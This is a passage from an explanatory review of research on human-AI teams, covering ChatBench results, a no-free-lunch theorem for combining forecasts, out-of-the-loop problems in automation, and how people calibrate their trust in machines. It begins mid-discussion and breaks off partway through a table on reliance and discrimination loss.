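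They also conclude that automation is inevitable as AI improves, since the upper limit is finite whenever there is any overlap. This conclusion depends on defining overlap as a share of the AI's evidence. If that share stays fixed while the AI improves, the AI acquires more and more of what the person knows. Whether the team stays ahead in the long run therefore depends on how much of the person's evidence the AI never acquires. If the AI never acquires more than half of it, the same formula keeps a team with a trust weight of 1 ahead of the AI at any capability, though by a shrinking margin.

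### A test with two language models

Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, a dataset with the same subjects and the same two AIs (GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b) as Riedl and Weidmann's. Online workers answered each multiple-choice question alone, stated their confidence, then talked to one of the AIs and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Workers got 61.2% right alone and 82.4% with an AI.

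| AI | AI alone | Team | Team right, AI wrong | AI right, team wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% | 51 answers | 89 answers |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% | 74 answers | 66 answers |

GPT-4o beat its teams by a statistically significant margin, and Llama's performance was indistinguishable from that of its teams. How workers responded to right and wrong advice depended little on which AI they had. The gains differed mainly because the AIs differed in how often they were right.

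Riedl and Weidmann, by contrast, found that people with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone, but in their analysis GPT-4o alone scored only 71%. The two analyses probably disagree because they measured the AI differently. Kong and colleagues scored the answer the AI recommended during the conversation with the worker, and they left out 685 of 2,884 pairs in which the AI never committed to an answer. Under full automation, the AI would have to answer those questions too, without a worker's prompts. Their 88.4% is therefore a generous estimate of what GPT-4o would achieve by itself.

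The estimated trust weight was 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.246 to 0.322. Kong and colleagues interpret this as serious undertrust, since workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight. But the researchers measured that evidence by how often the AI got each question right in up to 50 attempts, and workers never saw those results. The weight may be low partly because workers couldn't tell which questions the AI was good at. Workers also followed GPT-4o on 70% of disagreements, which doesn't suggest deep distrust.

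To estimate the gain from calibrating trust, Kong and colleagues simulated a rule for settling disagreements between the worker and the AI. It chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements and raised the team's accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, still below the AI's own accuracy. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers had done. Kong and colleagues think this is because workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, whereas the rule used only the confidence and the record.

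The Llama result is encouraging for teams because it suggests that people had some useful evidence about when that model was wrong. The GPT-4o result is less encouraging because a gain of 2.6 points would not have been enough to beat the AI. Even that gain may be more than any training or display could achieve, since a worker can't look up the AI's record on a new question.

### Can a fixed rule guarantee a good result?

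The ideal reasoner knows how her evidence overlaps with the AI's. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, show how little a team can guarantee without that knowledge. In their setting, two or more parties each give a probability that the answer is yes. Each party is calibrated, meaning that when it gives 70%, the answer is yes in 70% of those cases. A fixed rule, such as averaging the probabilities or following the more confident party, then turns the probabilities into a single yes or no.

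Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the *least* accurate party, whatever the cases are like. This is a much weaker requirement than complementarity. They prove that every reliable rule in effect always follows the same party, except perhaps when another party is completely certain.

A small invented example shows what can go wrong. A radiologist and an AI each give a probability of cancer for 15 scans:

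| Scans | Radiologist | AI | Actual cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 1 |

Both parties are calibrated. Each gives ten scans a 90% chance of cancer, and nine of them show cancer. Each gives the other five a 20% chance, and one of them does. Alone, each party is right on 13 of the 15 scans. On the two scans where they disagree, the more confident party says cancer and is wrong, so a team that follows the more confident party gets only 12 right. Averaging their estimates gives 55% on those two scans, so the team still wrongly says cancer. A team that follows the less confident party gets 14 right here, but by the theorem there are other sets of cases on which that rule does worse than both parties.

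The example works because calibration describes each party's predictions separately. The radiologist's 90% is accurate across the ten scans that get it, but not on the one scan where the AI disagrees. The exception is a calibrated party that gives exactly 100%, which is right whatever anyone else predicts. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party could make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes.

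The theorem implies that a rule which sometimes beats both parties must do worse than both in some other possible setting. That setting may be rare in practice, so teams don't necessarily fail most of the time. Peng and colleagues name two kinds of extra structure that let other methods succeed. One is independence between the parties' mistakes, which nobody can assume with a person and an AI. The other is data on how both parties did on the same past cases, from which a designer can learn whom to believe when they disagree. Steyvers and colleagues' statistical model used data of this kind, as do the rules that learn which cases to send to which party.

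Campagner and colleagues reply that a person can decide case by case, using details of the situation. This does escape the theorem, because a radiologist who looks at the scan again has more information than the two probabilities. But Campagner and colleagues understate the theorem when they describe it as applying only to rules based on each party's overall accuracy. It covers any fixed rule that uses the probabilities both parties give for each case, and many real decision aids offer little more than that. To escape the theorem, the person therefore has to know something about the case or the AI that the probabilities leave out.

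### What the Kong model leaves out

The person in the Kong model uses the same two weights for every case. She can't learn that the software reads scans with surgical scars poorly and discount it only on those scans, although such knowledge would let her correct its mistakes. The model also assumes that the AI's output conveys all the evidence behind it, but a bare answer conveys much less.

Bell-curve scores suit evidence made up of many small cues much better than a single decisive fact, such as an earlier scan showing that a suspicious spot has not changed for ten years. Campagner and colleagues discuss what psychologists traditionally call "broken leg" cases, uncommon cases in which a person correctly spots an algorithm's error. A person's most valuable contributions may come in such cases, and the model could underestimate them.

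The main model assumes that the two possible answers are equally likely, which is far from true in cancer screening. Kong and colleagues extend it to unequal odds and find that the range of settings in which the person or the AI does best alone can grow but never shrink. They also reduced ChatBench's four options per question to right and wrong. The formula for solo accuracy then gives about 84% for GPT-4o and 82% for Llama, compared with measured values of 88.4% and 78.7%. They sorted the two AIs into regions by comparing measured accuracies rather than with the formula, so the test doesn't check whether the model puts the boundaries between regions in the right place.

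The data barely constrain overlap, the most distinctive part of the model. One method estimated it at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, while another estimated 0.48 and 0.37, reversing which of the two had more overlap. Estimates of awareness were 0.32 by one method and 1 by the other. Kong and colleagues prefer the lower overlap figures, which they estimated more directly, and they acknowledge that the data only weakly identify awareness. Their two estimates of the trust weight, 0.285 and 0.254, are much closer.

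The participants were online workers answering exam questions, often in subjects they didn't know well. A specialist may have more evidence to contribute, but more of it may overlap with what an AI has learned from her profession's records. Kong and colleagues propose applying the same method to radiologists. This would require each radiologist's reading with and without the AI, the AI's own reading and a reliable diagnosis for every case.

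## Why do people lose awareness of work that a machine is doing?

The Kong model takes a person's knowledge of each case as given. In practice, that knowledge depends partly on the machine, because people who mostly watch a machine work end up knowing less about the task. When they suddenly have to act, they do so slowly or badly, which human factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

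Losing awareness can be enough to erase a team's advantage over the AI alone. In the Kong model, a person who gets 76.0% of cases right alone and an AI that gets 78.1% right reach 80.1% as a team, if she already has half of the AI's evidence and her trust weight is 1. If she then loses track of some of the evidence that only she had, so that her own accuracy falls to 72.3%, the team's accuracy falls to 77.7%, which is below the AI's.

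### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave the classic account of the problem, drawing on process plants and aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers often automate because they think operators are unreliable, yet leave operators the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching for faults and taking over when one appears. When operators have to take over, something is probably wrong with the plant, so they need more skill than usual, but automation has removed the daily practice that would have kept their skill up.

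Even an operator whose skills had not faded would lack a current picture of a plant that a machine has been running. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They remembered the results of their earlier predictions and decisions, which are more useful than raw readings but take time to build up. Someone who has to take over quickly from an automatic controller must act on very little information.

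Watching is also hard in itself. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but somebody then has to notice when an alarm isn't working. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a 1987 airliner crash at Detroit in which the crew had not set the wings correctly for take-off and the automatic warning they relied on failed. All but one of the people aboard died.

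Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the operator may be unable to check the machine she supervises. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks her to make sure it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than she can, and does it faster, she can't follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If her judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear on what basis she should overrule them. A weak partner in any human-AI team faces the same obstacle, but here the division of work has helped to make the operator weak.

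### What changes when a person stops doing the task?

People lose awareness of automated work partly because they turn their attention to other tasks, and freeing them to do so is often why the work was automated. Trusting the machine too much makes this worse. People also get less feedback, because a controller that keeps correcting for a fault can hide it. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for an engine that was losing power. The crew didn't realise what was happening until the autopilot stopped compensating, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before they recovered it.

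The third change is harder to see from outside. People who no longer have to choose an action can read the same information without working out what it means. Endsley and Kiris tested the effects of this in 1995 with a simulated navigation task, in which participants chose routes with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. They compared five levels of control: the participant decided without help, the system recommended a route, the system acted if the participant agreed, the system acted unless the participant objected, or the system decided alone. Then the system failed and participants had to decide for themselves.

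After the automation failed, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked manually, and they were less aware of the situation. People who had worked with intermediate levels of control stayed more aware. Participants under automation could still report basic facts, but they understood less of what those facts meant for their goal. Endsley and Kiris concluded that participants most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from active to passive processing. The pattern supports this conclusion, since people who had stopped paying attention should have missed the basic facts as well.

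A later experiment by Kaber and Endsley complicates this account. Thirty students had to select and eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. The experiment compared ten levels of automation, which divided four functions between student and computer: monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. In some trials, control returned to the student at three random moments, for a minute each time. Students dealt with the most boxes when the computer only helped to carry out their choices, and did worse when they and the computer generated options jointly.

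Endsley and Kaber give further results, apparently from the same experiment, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Automating the choice between options *raised* the students' awareness and lowered their workload. But when the automation failed, students recovered worse if they had not been carrying out the task themselves. So they could know more about the situation and still lack what they needed to take over. Not having to decide may have freed them to look around, but the task was so simple that it is hard to tell whether the same would happen in a cockpit.

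### How do researchers measure awareness?

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is the best-known way to stop a simulation and test what people know. The experimenter freezes the task at an unannounced moment, blanks the displays and asks about all three levels of awareness. An operator in a simulated power plant might have to say whether a valve is open, whether the pressure is normal for this stage of a test, and whether it will pass a limit in the next minute.

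In Kaber and Endsley's experiment, each student faced three such freezes in the awareness trials. The sudden returns to manual control took place in separate trials. This kept the questions from disturbing the takeovers, but it also meant the researchers didn't measure what a student knew when she had to take over.

SAGAT measures what people can remember and report, and some researchers think this leaves out much of awareness. An experienced operator may not remember a pressure reading because she knows where to find it. One alternative is to leave the displays on and ask questions while the work continues. Asking people to rate their own awareness is easier, but a person who missed something generally doesn't know it. Eye tracking shows where somebody looked but not what she understood. Bainbridge similarly pointed out that operators required to keep a log can write down numbers without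 noticing what they are.

The National Academies cite a meta-analysis that found 47 studies, in a range of fields, in which these measures of awareness predicted how well people performed. That count doesn't show how often awareness failed to predict performance, and a correlation doesn't establish that raising awareness would help.

### Does more automation lead to worse takeovers?

More automation may help people more while it works but leave them worse off if it fails. Researchers call this suspected trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, illustrate it with software that helps surgeons orient themselves during an operation. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but if it fails, they should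 do worse than they would with a less automated one.

Onnasch, Wickens and two co-authors tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked each experiment's systems from least to most automated, ranked them again by each outcome, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. They treated any difference that wasn't statistically significant as a tie.

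The measure of agreement, Kendall's τ, compares the systems two at a time. If there are no ties, then

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Three systems form three pairs. If performance rises with automation in two pairs and falls in the third, τ is (2 - 1)/3, or about 0.33. A value of +1 means that the more automated system did better in every pair, and -1 means that it did worse in every pair.

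| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | -0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | -0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | -0.24 |

On average, more automation was associated with better routine performance, worse performance when people had to take over, and lower awareness. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. Awareness fell with automation in five experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two. Some errors, such as following wrong advice, were also counted as signs of lost awareness, which makes the link between awareness and performance partly circular.

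The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments where the less automated system only analysed information and the more automated one chose or carried out actions. In these, τ was +0.68 for routine performance and -0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers suggest keeping people involved in choosing actions wherever a bad takeover would be serious. That fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, but there is very little evidence for the -0.90. Only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from a research group that included two of the researchers who did the meta-analysis.

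### When is more automation worth the risk?

Kendall's τ shows the direction of an effect but not its size, so a designer can't use it to decide whether a trade-off is worth making. That decision depends on how much performance improves on routine cases, how much it falls when the automation fails, and how often that happens.

Suppose that a more automated system raises the team's accuracy by 2 percentage points on routine cases and lowers it by 40 points when the automation fails. These numbers are invented. If *p* is the share of cases in which the automation fails, the average change is

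$$2(1 - p) - 40p$$

Average accuracy rises only when *p*, the automation's failure rate, is below 2/42, or about 4.8%. It rises by 1.58 points at a failure rate of 1% and falls by 2.2 points at 10%.

The threshold depends on how serious a mistake is. If mistakes during a failure are ten times as serious as routine ones, the loss counts as 400 points instead of 40, and the more automated system is better only when the failure rate is below about 0.5%. Airlines are in roughly this position, because a bad takeover can kill everyone aboard.

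A more reliable machine may also lead to worse takeovers, because people watch it less and get less practice. Suppose engineers halve the failure rate from 4% to 2%, but the loss at each failure doubles from 40 points to 80. The average gain rises only from 0.32 points to 0.36. Experiments with several failures in a single session are poorly suited to testing whether real losses grow this fast, because participants who have just seen the automation fail are likely to watch for the next failure.

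### Does the trade-off hold for experts?

Most of the evidence comes from students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis tested anyone other than students. One of the four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning found little sign of a trade-off in these four experiments alone. They also report that several airlines had dropped policies based on fixed levels of automation, because pilots combine autopilot features in ways that don't form a single scale.

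The criticism of the samples is fair, but the four experiments can't show that experts are immune. Only one measured performance after a breakdown. It tested air traffic controllers and found no significant difference, which isn't enough to settle the question.

Jamieson and Skraaning then ran their own test, described in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room tested the plant's pressure relief system with the support of software, which had one manual version and three increasingly automated ones. During the test, a valve failed to close. Awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts, and neither workload nor the handling of the fault changed as predicted. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is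 of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. The most basic is that the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation stops working or gives bad advice, whereas here the software kept working and the valve failed. Software that helps a crew manage faults could well improve their response to a faulty valve.

A reasonable answer to this objection is that automation often goes wrong because of a fault in something it depends on, and operators may not care where the fault began. In 2009, a faulty altimeter on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 gave a false reading during the approach to Amsterdam. The automatic throttle responded as designed by cutting engine power, and the aircraft crashed. A useful theory of takeovers should cover such cases. But the valve in the simulator is a weaker test than the altimeter, because it doesn't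 appear to have led the software to do anything wrong.

The second objection, about how awareness was measured, seriously weakens the finding that it rose. After each scenario, the crews rated how important various plant parameters had been. Wickens and colleagues argue that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. A good rating might therefore reflect general knowledge of the plant. By the end of a scenario, a crew may also have worked out what it had missed earlier.

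Third, the crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems with the more automated versions. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight because performance hadn't changed. Self-reports are weak evidence about awareness, since people may not know what they missed, but experienced operators can often tell when they would struggle with something harder.

Fourth, the experiment had only eight crews. A rough calculation suggests that a simple comparison of two versions with eight crews would usually reveal a difference only if it were larger than its standard deviation across crews, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss. Every scenario also involved a stuck valve, so the later failures can't have surprised the crews much. Finally, the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test whether gains on routine work trade off against losses after a failure.

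Wickens and colleagues raise these objections but still call it an open issue whether the effect applies in real workplaces, and that seems right. Accident reports show that experienced crews do lose track of what automation is doing, but they leave out the takeovers that went well. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), an experiment with professional pilots, offers limited support for keeping people involved. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified targets and the pilots decided whether to fire than when the computer did everything. This result concerns alertness while the automation was working and doesn't show how well the pilots would have recovered from a failure.

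### Handing over control

A newer experiment suggests that how a task is handed to automation also matters. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 US Army aviators on simultaneous tasks that imitate the demands of a cockpit. Software estimated each aviator's workload to determine when automation should help. In some sessions the automation took over a task without the aviator's consent, and in others the aviator chose whether to hand it over. The experimenters also varied whether the display explained what the automation was doing and why.

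Aviators understood the situation much better across these transitions when the handover was voluntary. A plausible reason is that people who decide to give up a task have just taken stock of it, unlike those who lose it without warning. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, explanatory displays increased workload and lowered comprehension. The experiment combined SAGAT, self-ratings and eye tracking, which makes its findings on awareness more credible than if it had used only one of them. But the tasks were far simpler than flying a helicopter on a mission, and the experiment studied planned transfers of control, whereas a pilot can't choose when automation breaks down.

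### Watching AI agents

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, put office workers in a position like the one Bainbridge described. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's commentary, applies her argument to workplaces where agents do the work and a person monitors them in case something goes wrong. The commentary argues by analogy and offers no measurements, so parts of the analogy may not hold.

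People taking over from an AI agent are often under less time pressure than pilots taking over from an autopilot. Bainbridge thought operators could take over manually if the process could be left for several minutes while they found out what was happening. An agent drafting a report or editing a copy of some software can usually stop without harm, unlike an aircraft in flight. Operators have less time when an agent sends payments or changes a live system.

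A person who reviews a program written by an AI agent lacks the picture of the work that she would have gained by writing it herself. She has to reconstruct the reasons for rejecting other designs or do without them. Stopping the agent gives her time to do this, but it also uses up the time that the agent was supposed to save. If she skips the reconstruction, she can judge only whether the result looks acceptable, like Bainbridge's operator.

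Some systems work too fast, or handle too many cases, for anyone to review each action. The National Academies describe people who oversee these systems as "on the loop". Nobody expects them to catch an error before it happens, though they may be able to switch the system off or change its behavior afterwards. On each case, the system performs as it would under full automation. The person can add to its performance only by noticing a pattern in the errors and improving how the system handles later cases.

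## Why do people trust a machine too much or too little?

How closely people check a machine depends partly on how much they trust it. Researchers have often found people trusting a machine so much that they accept its mistakes, or so little that they lose its help. This happens partly because people learn what a machine can do mostly by using it and checking the results, so their trust affects the evidence they get.

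### What do people base their trust on?

Lee and See describe three kinds of information that people base their trust on. Performance is what the machine does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. A radiologist might trust her software because it graded last month's scans well (performance), because it looks at the same features of a cluster of specks as she does (process), or because its developer built it to screen healthy women, which is how she uses it (purpose).

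Trust between people often begins with predictable behaviour and later becomes something like faith. With a machine, it can start with faith, because new users often have a description of what the machine is for but no record of how well it works. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators who had read such a description strongly trusted the machine's purpose from the beginning.

People base their trust in a machine partly on calculation, but also on reputation, gossip and their emotional reaction when it fails unexpectedly. For example, people respond more slowly to alarms that are often false, but in one experiment a rumour that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this delay. Lee and See also report that a small unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large constant one. This is fairly sensible, since an operator can compensate for an error that is always the same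 size.

Operators tend to work manually when they have more confidence in themselves than trust in the machine. That confidence can be misplaced. In one experiment, people rated their own ability above that of automation modelled on their behaviour, even though it performed exactly as well as they did.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe three ways trust can match or fail to match what a machine can do. Two of them are calibration, which is the overall match, and resolution, which is how sharply trust rises and falls with the machine's capability. Suppose software grades 95% of scans correctly when the breast tissue is mostly fatty and 65% when it is dense, and a clinic sees equal numbers of each. A radiologist who expects the software to be right 80% of the time on every scan is calibrated on average. But her trust has no resolution, so she trusts the software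 too much on dense tissue and too little on fatty tissue.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine (functional specificity) or a particular time (temporal specificity). A radiologist with high specificity might trust the software to find lumps but not specks, and trust it less for a while after an update. People can make these distinctions to some extent. In simulations of industrial plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. This is harder with an AI model, because its weak spots rarely correspond to separate parts that a user can see.

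### Why isn't calibrated trust enough?

Suppose a person and an AI answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and the person gets 70 right and the AI gets 80. They agree on 70 questions and are right on 60 of those. On the other 30, the AI is right 20 times and the person 10 times. If the team always keeps a shared answer, its score depends on how the person settles the 30 disagreements.

| How the person settles disagreements | Follows the AI when it is right | Follows the AI when it is wrong | Team's score |
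|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 0% | 0% | 70 |
| Follows the AI in a random two thirds | 67% | 67% | 76.7 |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 100% | 80 |
| Follows it selectively | 90% | 40% | 84 |
| Always picks the right answer | 100% | 0% | 90 |

The team scores less than the AI alone when the person follows the AI in a random two thirds of disagreements, even though she seems well calibrated because the AI is right in two thirds of them. If she knows only that the AI is right more often than she is, she should follow it every time. The team then scores 80, the same as the AI alone.

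To beat the AI, she has to follow it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Let *a* be the share of disagreements in which she follows the AI when it is right, and *b* the share when it is wrong. She gets 20*a* of the first group right and 10(1 - *b*) of the second, while the AI alone gets 20 right. The team therefore beats the AI when

$$20a + 10(1 - b) > 20 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 2a - b > 1$$

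For the selective person, 2*a* - *b* is 1.4. For anyone who follows the AI at random, *a* equals *b*, so 2*a* - *b* equals *a*, which can't exceed 1. A person who follows fewer than half of the AI's right answers can't beat it even if she rejects every wrong one.

The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. If the AI is right in *m* disagreements and the person in *n*, the team beats the AI alone only when *n*(1 - *b*) > *m*(1 - *a*). Suppose the AI is right in 27 of the 30 disagreements instead of 20, and the person tells good advice from bad as well as before. The team now scores 86.1 and the AI 87, because the person has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to reject by accident.

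### How do trust and awareness affect each other?

A person who trusts a machine checks it less, so she knows less about the cases it handles and misses the mistakes that would have lowered her trust. Lee and See note that trust can keep growing this way even while the machine makes occasional errors.

Checking a machine less often can make it seem more reliable. Suppose software is wrong on 5% of scans, and a radiologist checks a random half of them, catching every error among those she checks. She finds errors in 2.5% of all scans. If she later checks only a tenth, she finds errors in 0.5%. If she counts every unchecked scan as correct, the software seems to make a fifth as many errors as before, although it hasn't changed. She could avoid this mistake by dividing the errors she finds by the number of scans she checks, which gives about 5% in both cases. But if she checks only a tenth of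 the scans, she would need a long time to get a usable estimate.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people notice a machine's failures. In two experiments, people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. For some people, the automation caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

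After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. This suggests that people check a machine less when its behaviour seems settled, and not only when it is very good. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or changing. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* likewise concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Lee and See report that later experiments with experienced pilots and with rarer failures produced the same findings.

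Missing a machine's failures doesn't prove that a person trusted it too much. Someone with three tasks has to neglect something, and a machine that rarely fails is a reasonable thing to neglect. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which introduces a questionnaire on complacency, notes that definitions of the term generally require a person to monitor less than she should. To show that she did, researchers would have to work out how much checking was worth the time it took from her other tasks.

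Being busy may also stop people from learning how reliable a machine is. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that operators under a high workload may fall back on their earlier judgement instead of updating it. This is a conjecture, because participants in that study had only one task. If it is right, people on a busy shift would be slow to notice that a machine has become less reliable.

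Distrust can also sustain itself, because an operator who doesn't use a machine doesn't see it succeed. This matters most for machines that carry out actions. A radiologist can see which regions her software marks without relying on it, but an operator who runs a pump by hand can't see how well the automatic controller would have run it. Lee and See think this may be one reason trust doesn't fully recover after a faulty machine improves. Two people with slightly different first impressions can therefore end up with one using the machine for everything and the other not using it at all.

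### Do people reject algorithms that make mistakes?

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies of what happens when people see a forecasting model make mistakes. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers for a business school and predicted how well real past students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first watched the model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 of their own, some did both and some did neither. All but the last group learned how the students had actually done. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

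The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's on the student task, and nearly twice as large on a second task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Among participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. They were still less likely to bet on the model than participants who had never seen it make a forecast. Seeing the model's mistakes consistently lowered people's confidence in it, while seeing people's larger mistakes usually made no clear difference to confidence in people.

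Unrealistic expectations may be part of the explanation. In one of the airline studies, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and those who had watched it expected about 15. It ranked only 6 exactly right, but it was still the better bet because people got only about 2. So people can become more realistic about a machine and still make a worse choice about whether to use it.

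Participants had to choose one forecaster for all the remaining rounds, so these studies don't show whether people can tell when a model is wrong. Some evidence suggests similar reluctance in business. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer forecasting errors. The survey doesn't show that the algorithms caused the difference, since firms that use them may be better at forecasting for other reasons.

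Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. In one of their six experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true weight. The experimenters told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. They then measured how far each participant moved towards it:

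$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}}{\text{advice} - \text{first guess}}$$

A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The average weight given to advice was 0.45 when it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when it came from other people. A participant who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore move to 152 on an algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's. Logg and colleagues also asked 199 researchers to predict the result of a similar experiment, and the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

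The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in Dietvorst's control groups, who had not seen the model perform, chose it more often than the human. Their own participants also had no chance to see the algorithm make mistakes, and most of their experiments compared it with another adviser. The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own.

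People can prefer algorithmic advice to human advice and still give it too little weight. The advice in the photograph experiment was the average of 415 people's guesses and almost exactly right, so participants would have done better to move most of the way towards it. In another of the experiments, professionals who regularly make forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than other people did, and were less accurate as a result. Experts often have more evidence of their own, but these professionals relied on theirs too much.

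### Do fluent or fast answers mislead people?

A language model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. In conversation, hesitation is a useful sign of doubt, so a user who looks for it in a model's prose may trust good and bad answers about equally. Wording alone can also affect how readily people accept a system. Lee and See cite research in which dominant people preferred software with directive phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive people preferred "Perhaps you should do this".

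The 2026 ChatBench data fit this concern but don't establish it. A rough calculation from the totals that Kong and colleagues report suggests that workers ended up with the right answer on about 91% of the questions that GPT-4o got right, about 38% of those it got wrong, and about a third of those that Llama got wrong. So workers didn't accept everything, but they also got most of the questions wrong that the models did. Many would have missed those questions on their own, and nobody varied the models' wording while keeping the answers the same, so the data can't show how much of this was due to fluency.

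The speed of advice might also matter. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people searched for targets from a simulated drone while an AI, which was not a language model, marked each object as a target or not by the colour of a frame around it. One version of the AI was faster but less accurate than the other. When the AI was wrong, people were right 50.2% of the time with the faster version and 61.1% with the slower one.

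Baker and colleagues' term for the response to the fast AI, "blind compliance", is too strong, because a person who blindly followed the AI in a choice between two answers would be wrong every time its cue was wrong. Speed and accuracy also changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Still, people with calibrated trust should have followed the less accurate AI less often, and these participants seem to have followed more of its wrong cues.

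### How can researchers tell the wrong amount of reliance from the wrong cases?

Questionnaires are the most direct measure of trust, but their results don't always match what people do. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire noticed 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers noticed 18.7%. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites other research linking higher stated trust to worse monitoring. The results may conflict because a general inclination to trust machines differs from trust in a particular machine. Similarly, in the forecasting studies, most people who said they were equally confident in the model and in the human still bet on the human.

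Switching rates measure behaviour instead. Researchers record a person's first answer, show her the AI's, and count how often she switches to it when the two differ. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines her reliance level this way, as the share of disagreements in which she chooses the AI's answer. But a single rate can't show whether she switched in the right cases. The trust weight in the Kong model has the same limitation.

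Counting mistakes doesn't settle whether someone trusts the AI too much or too little either. In the 100-question example, the person who follows the AI at random rejects 6.7 right answers and accepts 6.7 wrong ones, on average. She underrelies and overrelies on the AI equally often, so it is unclear whether she should trust it more or less.

Guo and colleagues instead split the lost accuracy into two parts. They first calculate the best score a perfectly rational person could reach by choosing between the two answers on each case, then the best score that person could reach if required to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. The difference between these two scores is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The difference between the second score and the real person's score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI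 in the wrong cases.

The table applies this to the example, assuming that a rational person could always tell who was right.

| | Follows the AI at random | Follows it selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Share of disagreements in which she follows the AI | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Best possible score | 90 | 90 |
| Best possible score at her reliance level | 90 | 88 |
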